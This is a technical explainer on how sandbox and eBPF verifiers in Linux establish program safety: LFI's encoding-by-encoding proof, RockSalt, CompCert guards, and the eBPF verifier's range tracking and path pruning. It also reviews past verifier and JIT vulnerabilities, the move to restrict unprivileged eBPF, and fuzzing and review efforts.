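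- The address of the next instruction is inside the sandbox.
- x30 holds an address inside the sandbox or one of the three runtime addresses.

They then proved, for each allowed instruction separately, that if the invariant holds before the instruction runs, no access outside the sandbox succeeds, and afterwards either the program has stopped or the invariant still holds. Since the invariant is true when the module starts, it remains true after each step, whatever order the instructions run in, until the module stops or calls the runtime.

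Take the load `ldr x0, [x18]` from the example. The proof can assume only that the invariant holds, not that the addition ran just before the load, so x18 could hold an address up to 128 MiB outside the sandbox. Each of the eight bytes the load reads must therefore lie in the sandbox or in the unmapped 4 GiB on one side of it. If any byte is in the unmapped part, the hardware stops the program. Otherwise the load reads only the sandbox's own memory and changes x0, which is not part of the invariant. Execution then moves forward four bytes, either to another address in the sandbox or just past its end, where the processor cannot execute anything and the program stops.

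The 128 MiB margin exists for instructions that use the stack pointer and then move it. For example, `ldr x0, [sp], #-8` loads from the address in the stack pointer and then lowers the pointer by 8. If the pointer was at the start of the sandbox, it is now 8 bytes outside. A module can't reach the host's memory by repeating the instruction, because the second load would hit unmapped memory and stop the program.

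Some accesses could straddle a boundary, with one byte in unmapped memory and the next in the host's memory. Sotoudeh and Yedidia could not find a strict guarantee from ARM that the processor would stop before touching the second byte, so they proved the stronger result that no harmful access occurs even if the processor always carries out the rest of the access before stopping.

An ARM64 instruction has 32 bits, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible encodings. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran the LFI verifier on all of them to find the ones it accepts. For each accepted encoding, their tool took the instruction's effect from a formal ARM64 specification and used a solver to search for a starting state that satisfies the invariant but leads to a violation. For the proof, they had to write only the invariant by hand, which was about 20 lines. The run took about 20 hours on a machine with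 160 processor cores, and a second version of LFI, which packs its sandboxes more tightly, took about 20 hours more.

The solver found no bugs in the final verifier, but the work exposed errors and omissions in LFI's written specification about how runtime calls work and which memory is unmapped around the first and last sandboxes. Earlier versions of the verifier had been unsound because some allowed instructions changed registers in ways the developers had not expected. A search through every accepted encoding is well suited to finding such mistakes, if the formal specification describes the instructions correctly.

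This method also avoids RockSalt's gap between the proved checker and the one that runs. Yedidia's 2024 verifier had a 300-line core but relied on a larger third-party disassembler. Testing the real verifier on every encoding covers the disassembler's mistakes too, since a dangerous instruction that the verifier wrongly accepted would fail the solver's test. But the proof depends on the solver, the tool that translates the ARM specification for it, and the specification itself. Sotoudeh and Yedidia had to remove some of the specification's code for atomic memory operations because it crashed the translator. They also did not verify the runtime, which must set up the memory as the proof assumes and handle the module's requests safely.

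### Proving the compiler instead

A host could do without a checker if it had a compiler that provably adds the right guards. Kroll, Stewart and Appel built a prototype in *Portable Software Fault Isolation* (2014) using CompCert, a C compiler with a Coq proof that the compiled program behaves like the original. They inserted the guards while the program was in Cminor, an intermediate language that is the same for every processor. CompCert then compiled the result for PowerPC, ARM or x86, so they did not need a new verifier for each. They contrast this with RockSalt, which took about 15,000 lines of definitions and proofs for a single type of processor.

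CompCert's guarantee applies only to programs whose behaviour the language defines. A C program that divides by zero has no defined behaviour, so the compiler may turn it into anything, including code that leaves the sandbox. Kroll and colleagues therefore had to make every program well defined before compiling it. Their tool gives each variable an initial value, makes division by zero return 0, and allows calls through function pointers only to functions of the right type.

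The mask itself was a harder problem because CompCert represents an address as a block of memory and a position within it, not as a number, so the usual operations on an address's upper bits have no meaning there. Kroll and colleagues treated the mask as an external function and assumed that it always returns an address in the sandbox and leaves legal addresses unchanged. They proved in Coq that memory operations were safe at the Cminor level, but had not completed the proof for the final assembly code. Storing all addresses as plain integers and adding a masked offset to the sandbox's start only on access can avoid the assumption, because C defines that addition.

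A verified compiler can optimise a program after inserting the guards, because it does not have to leave them in a form that a checker will recognise. However, the proof protects only a host that knows the code came from this compiler, so the host must compile the program itself or trust whoever did. A checker such as RockSalt or LFI's can admit machine code from an untrusted source.

### The price of a provable checker

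The RockSalt and LFI checkers could be proved correct because their designers limited what the checkers had to recognise. RockSalt accepts a masked jump only if the mask comes directly before it, since a regular expression can describe that arrangement. This restriction caused little difficulty because Native Client's compiler already produced code in that form. LFI's designers removed an optimisation that earlier versions had used.

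The same method would be harder to apply to LFI on 64-bit x86, where the verifier has to recognise certain instruction sequences as single units. Sotoudeh and Yedidia say there are too many of these sequences to test one by one, although a solver could in principle handle whole groups at once. For processors with a manageable number of instructions, they suggest starting from the invariant and generating the checker automatically, by testing every possible encoding and allowing only those that preserve the invariant.

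## How does Linux decide that an eBPF program is safe?

LFI's verifier can check each instruction separately because the same few conditions hold before every one of them. The eBPF verifier cannot, because whether a load is safe depends on what its register holds at that moment, and therefore on the instructions that ran before it.

eBPF programs run at hooks such as the arrival of a network packet. Companies use them to filter and route traffic, measure performance and enforce security rules. A program has eleven 64-bit registers, r0 to r10, and a small stack of its own, but much of the data it works on belongs to the kernel. For example, it may read the packet or update a map, a table that the kernel stores for it.

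Packets and map entries lie in many places in kernel memory, next to data that the program must not touch. SFI can force a bad address into range because a module has one region for all its data. An eBPF program has no such region, so the verifier has to prove before the program runs that it will never use a bad address. The program's loads and stores then normally run without guards. This saves time, but if the verifier accepts a bad access, there is usually no mask or guard region to contain the damage.

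### What the verifier has to establish

The verifier gives each register a type: uninitialised, plain number, or one of several kinds of pointer. According to the Linux kernel documentation, r1 starts as a pointer to the context, a structure that describes the event. If the program copies r1 to r2, r2 gets the same type. If it adds r1 to itself, the result is a plain number, because the sum of two addresses is not a valid address. The verifier rejects any load or store that uses a plain number as an address.

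It also enforces rules that have no counterpart in SFI. Each of the programs in this table would fail.

| Requirement | A program that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Accesses go through a valid pointer | Puts the number 1 in r1 and writes to that address |
| Accesses stay in bounds | Reads above the top of its stack |
| Data is initialised | Reads a stack slot before writing to it |
| Kernel functions get suitable arguments | Passes a plain number where the function needs a pointer |
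| Borrowed objects go back | Looks up a network socket and ends without releasing it |
| The program ends | Loops forever |

The verifier can change a register's type even though the register's contents stay the same. A map lookup returns either a pointer to an entry or null, and the program must compare the result with null before using it. On the path where the result is not null, the verifier changes the type of the result and all its copies to an ordinary pointer.

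eBPF programs reach the rest of the kernel by calling functions that the kernel provides, and a packet filter may get a different set of functions from a tracing program. The verifier checks the arguments to each call but not the function's own code, which can also have flaws. After the call, the verifier treats registers r1 to r5 as uninitialised and gives r0 the type of the function's result.

The kernel has supported bounded loops since version 5.3 in 2019, as the *state pruning timeline* (2026) records. The verifier must be able to show, within a limit on its own work, that the loop ends. The documentation for Linux 6.17 still says, incorrectly, that a first pass rejects all loops.

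Often a program can pass the verifier only if the programmer has written a test into it. A packet can have any length, so the verifier cannot determine in advance whether its 13th byte exists. The kernel documentation gives an example that reads the protocol field of an Ethernet header.

| Instruction | What the verifier records |
|---|---|
| `r4 = data_end` | r4 points to the end of the packet |
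| `r3 = data` | r3 points to the start of the packet |
| `r5 = r3`, then `r5 += 14` | r5 points 14 bytes past r3 |
| `if r5 > r4 goto exit` | If execution continues, the packet has at least 14 bytes after r3 |
| `r0 = *(u16 *)(r3 + 12)` | The read uses bytes 12 and 13, so it is safe |

The verifier would reject the read without the comparison to the end of the packet. It also ignores such a comparison if the program has added to the pointer a number that might need more than 16 bits. The addition could have wrapped around to an address before the packet, so the pointer could be below the packet's end and still be outside the packet.

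### Tracking the numbers

To check an access at a variable offset, the verifier must determine how large the offset can be. It does this with range tracking, which keeps a description for each register of a set of numbers that must include every number the register can hold at run time. The description has to be short, so the verifier cannot list the numbers one by one.

One form of description is an interval, given by a smallest and a largest value. The same 64 bits can represent different numbers. If all of them are 1, they represent −1 as a signed number and the largest possible value as an unsigned number. Some instructions also use only the lower 32 bits. The 6.17 documentation mentions only a signed and an unsigned interval, but the code kept one such pair for the full register and another for its lower half, as *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF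 Verifier* describes for Linux 7.1-rc1. The 32-bit intervals matter in practice because compilers often clear the upper half of a register, calculate in 32 bits, and then use the full register with a pointer, as John Fastabend, who wrote the patch that tracks these intervals, pointed out.

In April 2026 the developers replaced the four intervals with two circular ranges, one for each width. Eduard Zingerman (2026) compares the 32-bit numbers to positions on a clock face, where the largest unsigned number comes just before 0. A range is an arc with a starting point and a length. For example, if a register holds either −1 or 0, its possible unsigned values are 4,294,967,295 and 0, and the only unsigned interval that contains both covers every 32-bit number. An arc that starts at 4,294,967,295 and continues for one step contains only those two values. The verifier can still compute signed and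 unsigned limits from the arc when needed. By September the new ranges were in a stable branch of the Linux kernel (2026).

The other form is a tristate number, or tnum, which records for each bit whether it is 0, 1 or unknown. For example, 01x0, where x is an unknown bit, means the number is either 4 (0100) or 6 (0110). The kernel stores a tnum as two 64-bit words, a mask with a 1 wherever the bit is unknown and a value with a 1 wherever the bit is certain to be 1.

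### Reading from an 8-byte buffer

Suppose r2 points to an 8-byte map entry and r1 holds a completely unknown number. The program limits r1 with a mask before using it as an offset into the entry. The tristate numbers below show only the lowest four bits because all higher bits are 0.

| Instruction | Numbers r1 can hold | Tristate number | Value, mask | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `r1 &= 6` | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0xx0 | 0, 6 | [0, 6] |
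| `r1 += 1` | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0xx1 | 1, 6 | [1, 7] |

In binary, 6 is 0110, so the AND clears every bit except the two in the middle, which stay unknown. The addition is less obvious because a carry can make other bits unknown. The kernel computes the smallest possible sum, 0001, and the largest, 0111, and marks as unknown every bit where they differ and every bit that was already unknown. The lowest bit of the sum is always 1.

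The program now adds r1 to r2 and reads from the resulting address. The entry's bytes are numbered 0 to 7. The verifier accepts a one-byte read because it stays inside the entry even at the largest offset, 7. It rejects a two-byte read because, at offset 7, the read would include byte 8, which is outside the entry. The verifier rejects it even though the read would be safe if r1 were 1, 3 or 5. An SFI checker would accept either read with the usual guard, because it enforces only the edges of the data region.

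The programmer can get the two-byte read accepted by inserting `if r1 > 6 goto exit` before adding r1 to r2. The verifier then refines r1's interval separately for each branch. If the jump is not taken, the interval becomes [1, 6], so a two-byte read reaches byte 7 at most. On a processor that requires aligned addresses, the verifier would still reject the read, because the tristate number shows that the offset is odd.

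Each form can express facts that the other cannot. If the program had added 2 instead of 1, r1 would hold 2, 4, 6 or 8. The tristate number would be xxx0, which covers all even numbers from 0 to 14, and the interval would be [2, 8], which also includes 3, 5 and 7. Together they leave exactly the four possible values.

The verifier also uses each form to tighten the other, but this does not always find the smallest set. In an example from *Detecting Empty Abstractions*, a register has the interval [10, 14] and the tristate number 1x0x, which allows 8, 9, 12 and 13. Only 12 and 13 satisfy both. The verifier lowers the top of the interval to 13, the largest number the tristate number allows, but leaves the bottom at 10, so the interval is safe but wider than necessary. The same researchers wrote a function that finds the next larger number matching a tristate number, and kernel developers have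 started to use it to tighten intervals.

### What makes one operation sound

For each arithmetic instruction, the verifier has an abstract operation that works on sets of numbers instead of single numbers. The operation is sound if its output contains every result that the instruction could produce from numbers in the input sets. In symbols, let γ(P) be the set of numbers that a tristate number P represents. An abstract operation F is sound for an instruction f if f(p, q) is in γ(F(P, Q)) for every p in γ(P) and every q in γ(Q).

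Each operation should be sound and have the smallest possible output. An operation that always returned "every bit unknown" would be sound, but the verifier would then reject almost any program that used the result as an offset. The kernel's addition of tristate numbers is sound and has the smallest possible output, but its multiplication can return a larger output than necessary. Linux 6.18 adopted a more precise multiplication, which *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (Edamana, Kurur and Cheramangalath, 2026) describes and proves sound.

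Both versions resemble long multiplication on paper. For each 1 in the multiplier, they add a shifted copy of the other number to a running total. The difficulty is handling unknown bits in the multiplier. An example is 3 multiplied by the binary number x1, where x is unknown, so the multiplier is either 1 or 3.

| | Tristate result | Numbers it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Actual products | | 3, 9 |
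| Before Linux 6.18 | xxx1 | All odd numbers from 1 to 15 |
| Since Linux 6.18 | x0x1 | 1, 3, 9, 11 |

Because the bit is unknown, the algorithm adds either 000 or 110 to the total of 3. The old version represented this choice as xx0, which treats the two unknown bits as independent and so also allows 010 and 100. As a result, the sum covers many products that can't occur. The new version computes both totals, 0011 and 1001, and marks a bit as known only where they agree. No tristate number could be more precise here, because any that contains both 3 and 9 also contains 1 and 11.

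Edamana and colleagues tested the old and new versions of multiplication on all pairs of 8-bit tristate numbers. The new version gave the best possible answer in 76 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for the old one, but did worse than the old one in about 3 percent. On full 64-bit numbers the two nearly always gave the same answer, because most products overflow. The new version takes 5.19 seconds for 10 million multiplications, compared with 4.52 for the old one.

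The proof is written in Rocq, which Morrisett and colleagues used for RockSalt when it was called Coq. It takes the multiplier one bit at a time and shows that if the tristate numbers contain the real multiplier, multiplicand and running total before a step, they still do after it. This follows from separate proofs that shifting, adding and combining two totals are each sound. The proof works for numbers of any length, whereas an earlier attempt with an automatic solver could not handle more than 8 bits.

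As with RockSalt, the program in the proof differs slightly from the one that runs in practice, in this case in the kernel. Edamana and colleagues also verified a C version, but they had to change how its functions pass tristate numbers to each other because their tool could not handle the kernel's method.

*Detecting Empty Abstractions* reports that Agni, a tool that translates the kernel's code into formulas for a solver, has shown the verifier's arithmetic and jump operations to be sound in kernel versions up to 7.1-rc1. Those proofs cover what a single instruction does to the ranges, but the verifier also has to apply the operations to the right paths.

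### Following the paths and skipping some

At a conditional jump, the verifier first checks whether the ranges determine the outcome. If r1 is between 1 and 7, a jump that requires r1 to be above 10 can never happen, so the verifier follows only the other path. If the ranges don't determine the outcome, it follows one path until the program exits and then goes back to follow the other. The verifier tracks ranges and types separately for each path, which is more precise than merging them. But the number of paths can double at every branch, so a program with 20 independent branches in a row has about a million paths.

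Path pruning keeps this manageable. At certain instructions, the verifier saves everything it has recorded about the registers and the stack. If it once reached an instruction with r1 between 1 and 7 and found everything after that point safe, it has also covered the case where r1 is between 1 and 3 and everything else is the same. It can therefore stop checking a path that arrives in that narrower state. If it had checked only 1 to 3, it would have to continue along a path that arrives with r1 between 1 and 7, because the values 4 to 7 might be unsafe.

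When the verifier compares states, it ignores registers that no longer matter, because states would rarely match otherwise. The kernel documentation gives a short program in which r0 is 1 on one path and 0 on the other when the paths meet. The next instruction overwrites r0, so the difference has no effect, and the verifier skips the rest of the second path. Since Linux 5.3, it has also ignored the exact range of a number unless some safety check depended on it. When the verifier skips a path, it has to copy the saved state's list of relevant registers back to the earlier states on that path. Otherwise a later comparison with one of those states might ignore a register that matters.

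A saved state counts as safe only after the verifier has followed every path from it to an exit. Without this rule, an endless loop that returned to an unchanged state would look like code that had already passed.

Pruning has to be as reliable as the arithmetic because the verifier never checks the rest of a path it prunes. When Zingerman introduced the circular ranges, he checked their operations with CBMC, a tool that searches C code for violations of stated properties. Within days, he had to correct the pruning code, which still compared only the smallest and largest values and so missed the gap in some ranges that wrap around.

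Developers also keep adjusting pruning so that the verifier skips more paths. Puranjay Mohan (2026) proposed relaxing how pruning compares links between registers, such as one holding a copy of another.

Once every path has passed or matched a saved state, the kernel normally sends the program to its just-in-time (JIT) compiler, so called because it runs when the program is loaded. If the compiler is off or cannot handle the program, an interpreter runs the eBPF instructions one by one. The kernel also changes the program after the check when it uses the interpreter. A Linux kernel commit of May 2026 fixed a bug in the step that rewrites calls for the interpreter, which had cut a 32-bit jump distance to 16 bits.

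### The size of the verifier

All this takes far more code than checking for masks. In August 2024 the verifier's main file, `verifier.c`, had at least 22,184 lines, according to a compiler warning in the Linux kernel's history.

| Checker | Size |
|---|---|
| Native Client's first validator | Fewer than 600 C statements |
| RockSalt | Fewer than 100 lines of C, plus tables |
| LFI's verifier of 2024 | A core of 300 lines, plus a disassembler |
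| eBPF's `verifier.c`, August 2024 | At least 22,184 lines |

The eBPF verifier is clearly dozens of times larger, even though lines and statements are different units and the kernel's file contains many comments. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the verifier's code checks the arguments of calls into the kernel, which an SFI system leaves to its runtime to check while the module is running.

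Developers have also changed the file often, with 493 commits by late January 2020 and 1,535 by August 2025, according to the Linux kernel's records. Alexei Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer, called it "huge" in 2026 and moved the comparison of states into a new file of 1,552 lines. The main file still had at least 15,251 lines that spring. Splitting it makes the code easier to read but does not reduce the amount of code the host has to trust.

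Native Client's rules could stay short because they concerned only instructions and addresses. The eBPF verifier needs new rules when the kernel offers programs a new kind of object, and better analysis when it rejects too many safe programs. Sotoudeh and Yedidia tested LFI's verifier on every possible input, but nobody can do this for the eBPF verifier because its result depends on the whole program.

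The path-by-path method is now changing. In November 2026, commits in the Linux kernel's development tree referred to a "join of states", an operation that combines the states from several paths into one that covers them all. Other commits extended scalar evolution, a compiler technique that finds an equation for how a register changes with each pass through a loop. The verifier can then use the equation to estimate the number of passes. Zingerman's *bpf verifier scalar evolution progress* explains that the eBPF version handles only registers that change by a fixed amount on each pass, on the assumption that most eBPF loops are simple counters or move a pointer through memory.

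## Why did Linux stop accepting eBPF programs from ordinary users?

In 2015 the kernel developers merged a change, released in Linux 4.4, that let any user load certain kinds of eBPF program. A user without special rights could attach a program to one of their own sockets, the endpoints through which a process exchanges network data, and the kernel would run it on every packet that came through. The verifier was the main barrier between an ordinary account and the kernel's memory, so one error in its analysis of a register could let a user overwrite the kernel's record of who is an administrator.

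### A branch that only the processor took

In December 2017 Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported an error in how the verifier handled constants, now listed as CVE-2017-16995 in the public catalogue of security flaws. eBPF instructions store most constants in 32 bits, although registers have 64. When an instruction copies a constant into a full register, the processor repeats the constant's top bit through the upper half, so −1 stays −1. When an instruction works only on the lower half, the processor fills the upper half with zeros, but the verifier computed the result as if the top bit were repeated here too.

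| Step | In the verifier | In the processor |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit copy of 0xFFFFFFFF into r9 | 0xFFFFFFFFFFFFFFFF | 0x00000000FFFFFFFF |
| Constant −1 in a 64-bit comparison | 0xFFFFFFFFFFFFFFFF | 0xFFFFFFFFFFFFFFFF |
| "Jump if r9 differs from −1" | Never jumps | Always jumps |

The verifier treated the branch as unreachable and did not check the code there, but the processor ran it. The kernel now replaces any instruction that the verifier did not check with a jump to itself, so the same mistake would make the program hang instead of running unchecked code.

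The error came from a 2016 change that let programs read map entries at variable offsets. To accept such programs, the verifier had to start tracking numbers, and it tracked this one incorrectly.

A similar error turned up in September 2026. According to vuln.today's *Ebpf*, a list of recent vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-98041 involves an instruction that jumps if a register's lower 32 bits are not zero. The verifier treated it as a test of all 64 bits and wrongly determined that the program would always jump. If the register held 4,294,967,296, for example, the program would not jump, because the lower 32 bits of that number are all zero.

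### Wrong bounds for half a register

The verifier once tracked the range of possible values only for full 64-bit registers, so it could infer little from a 32-bit comparison and rejected safe programs. Manfred Paul (2020), in *CVE-2020-8835*, explains that the developers added a function to extract more information from these comparisons, but that its logic was wrong.

Suppose a register holds a number between 1 and 4,294,967,297, which is 2³² + 1. Because the lower 32 bits of both limits equal 1, the function treated the register's lower 32 bits as equal to 1 too, although the register could hold 2. The same mistake in decimal would be to conclude that every number from 1 to 101 ends in 01 because both limits do.

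Paul used this bug at the Pwn2Own contest in 2020 to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's, and won $30,000. A second defence in the kernel should have stopped him. Before a program added a variable number to a pointer, extra instructions compared the number with a limit and replaced it with 0 if it was too large. But the kernel calculated each limit assuming that the verifier had been right so far. In Paul's example, a pointer starts at the beginning of a 4,000-byte region, and the program has a number that the verifier calculates as 1,000 but is really 2,500. Once the program adds that number to the pointer, the kernel sets the next limit as if 3,000 bytes remained, when only 1,500 do.

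| Addition | Position according to the verifier | Limit | Real position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3,999 | 2,500 |
| Second | 1,000 | 2,999 | 5,000 |

The number passes both tests, and the pointer ends up outside the region.

The developers removed the faulty function in March 2020. Fastabend's patch then gave the verifier separate 32-bit intervals. This was a sounder way to get the same precision, but it introduced CVE-2021-3490. For the bitwise operations AND and OR, the new 32-bit code did nothing if the lower halves of both operands were known, because the 64-bit code was supposed to fill in the exact result. But the 64-bit code did so only if all 64 bits were known, so when the upper half was unknown, neither updated the 32-bit interval. If the lower halves were 1 and 2, for example, the AND gave 0 while the interval still contained only the old value, 1. A later fix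 for XOR repeated the mistake.

Similar errors appeared in 2026. When a register can hold only −1 or 0, the verifier can split its analysis into two paths, one for each value, which is more precise than tracking an interval. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-31413* (2026) gives the kernel developers' explanation of the error. If the program applies AND to the register and a constant, 0 stays 0, so the verifier can continue that path with 0. The verifier also continued with 0 after an OR, but 0 OR 8, for example, is 8, so it analysed the path with the value 0 when the processor had 8.

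BellSoft's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026) describes a bug in how the verifier tracked the return values of security hooks. When a program loaded a hook's return value into a register, the verifier should have replaced the register's old range of possible values with the range that the hook could return. Instead, it kept only the values that were in both ranges. If the register had held 0 and the hook could return anything from −4,095 to 0, the verifier would conclude that the hook had returned 0.

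Several of these bugs came from attempts to make the verifier accept more programs or track values more precisely. Each new rule for narrowing the range of possible values can exclude one that occurs when the program runs.

### Arithmetic on pointers that may be null

Some functions return either a pointer or null. If a program adds 1 to the result before testing it, a null pointer becomes the number 1, and the verifier's assumption about a later null test is then wrong. The verifier therefore prohibited arithmetic on a list of "maybe null" pointer types. Kernel developers later added more such types but left some off the list.

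This caused CVE-2022-23222. A program could copy such a pointer, add to the copy, and then test whether the original was null. On the path where it was, the verifier assumed every copy was 0, including the one the program had changed. Google's allowlist for 64-bit Native Client would instead have rejected anything Google forgot to list. The kernel developers replaced the separate types with a single "may be null" flag that applies to any pointer, so one check now covers them all.

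Sisto (2025) gives a related example, CVE-2021-4204, in *On the security of eBPF Linux kernel extensions*. A program could reserve 64 bytes in a shared buffer and then hand them back with a pointer 128 bytes past the original one. Neither the verifier nor the kernel function that received the pointer checked the offset, so proving the arithmetic correct would not have helped.

### Paths that the verifier should have followed

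In Linux 5.3, the verifier began ignoring exact ranges that don't affect safety. This change let it accept larger programs, but it also introduced CVE-2023-2163.

Suppose a program sets r6 to 0 whenever r6 is greater than r9, and then uses r6 as an offset. The access is safe if r9 is 0, because r6 is then always 0, but if r9 is large, r6 can keep a large value. Whether the access is safe therefore depends on both registers, but the verifier recorded only that r6 mattered. After checking the path with the small r9, it could treat a path with a large r9 as already checked. Sisto's diagram shows the verifier skipping the path on which r6 "can be a large int".

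An eBPF program can go through a set of kernel objects with an iterator, which it keeps on its stack. Some iterators are trustworthy only while the program holds a lock that keeps the kernel from freeing those objects, so the verifier marks them as untrusted after the program releases the lock. In CVE-2026-90217 the verifier compared the right locations, but it did not compare these marks, according to syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), an automated assessment of a patch for the error. It could therefore match a path with an untrusted iterator to a saved state with a trusted one, and skip checking that path. According to vuln.today, the flaw had existed since Linux 6.7.

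Developers fixed several other pruning errors in the same year:

- In CIRCL's *CVE-2026-43030* (2026), the verifier could skip a path after comparing two packet pointers incorrectly, one of them marked as beyond the packet's end.
- In Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43009*, it did not correctly track which exact values mattered after an atomic operation, one that reads and changes memory in a single step.
- In Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081*, it mixed up the links between registers that differ by a constant.

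The pruning code has to compare every fact that could affect safety. If developers change the verifier to record a new kind of fact but forget to add it to the comparison, all the old tests still pass, and the verifier becomes unsound without any error in its arithmetic.

### Correct checks and wrong machine code

The JIT compiler can also break a program that the verifier correctly accepted. In April 2021 Piotr Krysiuk reported such a bug, CVE-2021-29154, in the compilers for x86. These processors have long and short jump instructions, and the short ones reach only nearby targets. The compiler makes several passes over the program, shortening jumps as the code between them shrinks, and stops when the program's total length no longer changes.

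The compiler calculated each backward jump by subtracting positions from two different passes. Some pieces of code could then grow while others shrank, so the program's total size could stay the same even though instructions had moved. The finished program could contain jumps to the wrong places, which on x86 may be in the middle of an instruction. The compiler now checks during the last pass whether any instruction has moved, and rejects the program if one has.

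Other compiler bugs resemble the one from 2017. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-68295* describes one on LoongArch, a Chinese processor design. After a signed 32-bit division with a negative result, the compiled code filled the register's upper half with ones, but the verifier treated those bits as zeros. If a program divided −8 by 2, the verifier calculated that the full register held 4,294,967,292, when it actually held −4.

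Min-gyu Kim (2026) reported a bug on IBM's s390x processors involving both the pruning code and the compiler. On some processors, a 32-bit operation does not clear the upper half of the register, so the verifier marks the operations after which the compiler must add an instruction to clear it. If pruning makes the verifier skip a path, it may never place the mark. Kim reported reading and writing arbitrary kernel memory as an unprivileged user, and blamed a recent change. Eduard Zingerman replied that the cause was probably much older, because the comparison of states had never taken these marks into account.

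Researchers have also tried to prove the compilers correct. In 2020 Luke Nelson and colleagues at the University of Washington published Jitterbug, which uses a solver to prove that the machine code for an eBPF instruction has the same effect as the instruction. They found 16 previously unknown bugs in five of the kernel's compilers and wrote a new, verified compiler for 32-bit RISC-V processors. But such proofs have to be updated as the kernel changes, and it gained a compiler for LoongArch processors two years later. Even if each instruction is translated correctly, the instructions' positions may be inconsistent after several passes, which was the problem in CVE-2021-29154.

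### The end of unprivileged loading

By August 2019 Starovoitov, who had helped open eBPF to ordinary users, had given up on making it safe for them and opposed further work to that end. The developers turned to dividing up an administrator's privileges, which Linux calls capabilities. Most uses of eBPF had required CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which covers much of what an administrator can do. Linux 5.8 introduced the narrower CAP_BPF in 2020. As Sisto explains, a process with CAP_BPF can create maps and load more types of program, but it also needs CAP_PERFMON for programs that trace the kernel and CAP_NET_ADMIN for those that handle network traffic.

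The kernel setting `unprivileged_bpf_disabled` controls whether ordinary users may load eBPF programs. The value 0 allows it, 1 blocks it until the machine restarts, and 2 blocks it but lets an administrator change the setting later. Since Linux 5.16, the kernel's build option `BPF_UNPRIV_DEFAULT_OFF` has been on by default, which makes 2 the starting value.

The option's help text (reproduced in Solar Designer, 2025, *Linux kernel: eBPF vulnerabilities*) explains that unprivileged BPF could exploit "certain potential speculative execution side-channel vulnerabilities on unmitigated affected hardware". It does not mention verifier bugs. In speculative execution, a processor runs instructions before determining whether they are needed, and this can reveal secrets even if the program obeys every rule the verifier enforces. Even a bug-free verifier would therefore not have removed the stated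 reason for the change.

Linux distributions also rely on the setting to protect against verifier bugs. In July 2025 a researcher using the name Van1sh reported eleven eBPF vulnerabilities to the kernel's security team and to a private mailing list for distributions. One was supposedly a pruning error that let any user become an administrator. The list received only summaries, so its members could not confirm the claims, but they concluded that a setting of 1 or 2 would remove the exposure completely. Solar Designer asked whether any distribution on the list still allowed unprivileged eBPF by default, and nobody said theirs did. This is weak evidence about any particular distribution, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64508* confirms that the default kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux does not allow it.

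Ordinary users can still load programs into the kernel if they are written in classic BPF, the older and much simpler language from which eBPF developed. Browsers and other applications use it in seccomp, a feature that restricts which system calls a process may make. The kernel checks these programs with separate, simpler code, then translates them to eBPF and usually compiles them. Ordinary users' code can therefore still reach the JIT compiler, even though the setting protects the eBPF verifier from them. Demi Marie Obenour asked whether Van1sh's bugs could also be exploited through classic BPF, since no one would recommend turning off seccomp. Solar Designer (2025) repeated the question that September and asked whether anyone knew of fixes.

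### Do bugs matter if only administrators can reach them?

When people report verifier bugs, the maintainers reply that eBPF's security depends on Linux privileges as well as on the verifier. An administrator gains little from a verifier bug, because an administrator can usually load a kernel module, which is machine code that no verifier checks. Red Hat rated its 2026 pruning bug only "Moderate" because its enterprise system restricts eBPF to root, the administrator's account. For the same reason, Solar Designer thought the eleven reports were "not that important to review and fix individually".

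I think the reply works for full administrators, but CAP_BPF exists so that a process can use eBPF without full administrator privileges. Daniel Wade (2026) tested a verifier bug from an account that had only CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON. In each of three runs, his program could read and write kernel memory at addresses he chose, and the account became root. After a series of patches corrected how the verifier tracks pointers in additions, it rejected the program in each of three runs. CAP_PERFMON already lets tracing programs read kernel memory, so the bug exposed less than it might seem to, but it also let the account change that memory, which neither privilege is meant to allow.

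Containers make the problem more serious. They separate groups of processes on one machine, often belonging to different customers, but all the groups share the host's kernel. A monitoring tool in a container may have CAP_BPF, and an attacker who takes over the tool gets it too. Since Linux 6.9, an administrator can also use a BPF token to let a container load selected kinds of program without giving it the privilege on the whole machine. Sisto lists malicious customers and compromised software suppliers among the threats to eBPF, and escape from a container among the possible results. In such cases the verifier again has to stop people the host's owner does not trust, as it did in 2015.

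### Reviews and random programs

Sisto counts 249 published vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2025 across the whole eBPF system, including map functions and compilers. Their average severity is 6.3 out of 10. The site vuln.today lists nine more in the kernel between 16 and 25 September 2026, five of them in the verifier.

The security company NCC Group reviewed the verifier's source code for the eBPF Foundation in 2024. That October the kernel developers fixed a bug that Nathaniel Theis of NCC Group had reported. The verifier had recently begun tracking when one register equals another plus a constant. It used the known range of one to narrow the range of the other, but did not distinguish 32-bit from 64-bit additions. If the first register holds 4,294,967,295, adding 1 in 32 bits gives 0, but the verifier computed 4,294,967,296. A review like this can find logic errors that no test has triggered,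 but it covers only the code as it stood at the time. The pruning bug that Red Hat rated Moderate in 2026 involved the same kind of link between registers.

Fuzzers, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs, can keep up with a changing verifier. Buzzer, a fuzzer that Google released in 2023, generates eBPF programs, runs the ones that the verifier accepts, and looks for effects that a safe program could not have. Google's researchers used it to find CVE-2023-2163. Buzzer misses errors that no generated program triggers and errors whose effects it does not look for.

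In 2024, Hao Sun and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich published a technique called state embedding that makes such errors easier to notice. They run a program that the verifier has accepted, record the values its registers hold, and build these values into a new version of the program. For example, if r1 was 7 at some point in the run, the new version might perform a forbidden operation there whenever r1 is 7. A sound verifier has to reject this version. If the verifier accepts it, it must have wrongly excluded 7 as a possible value of r1, and the researchers have found a bug without having to cause any damage. In a month they found 15 previously unknown bugs, two of which could give an ordinary user an administrator's rights. State embedding can reveal only errors that affect values from actual runs.

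### What Agni proves, and what it leaves out

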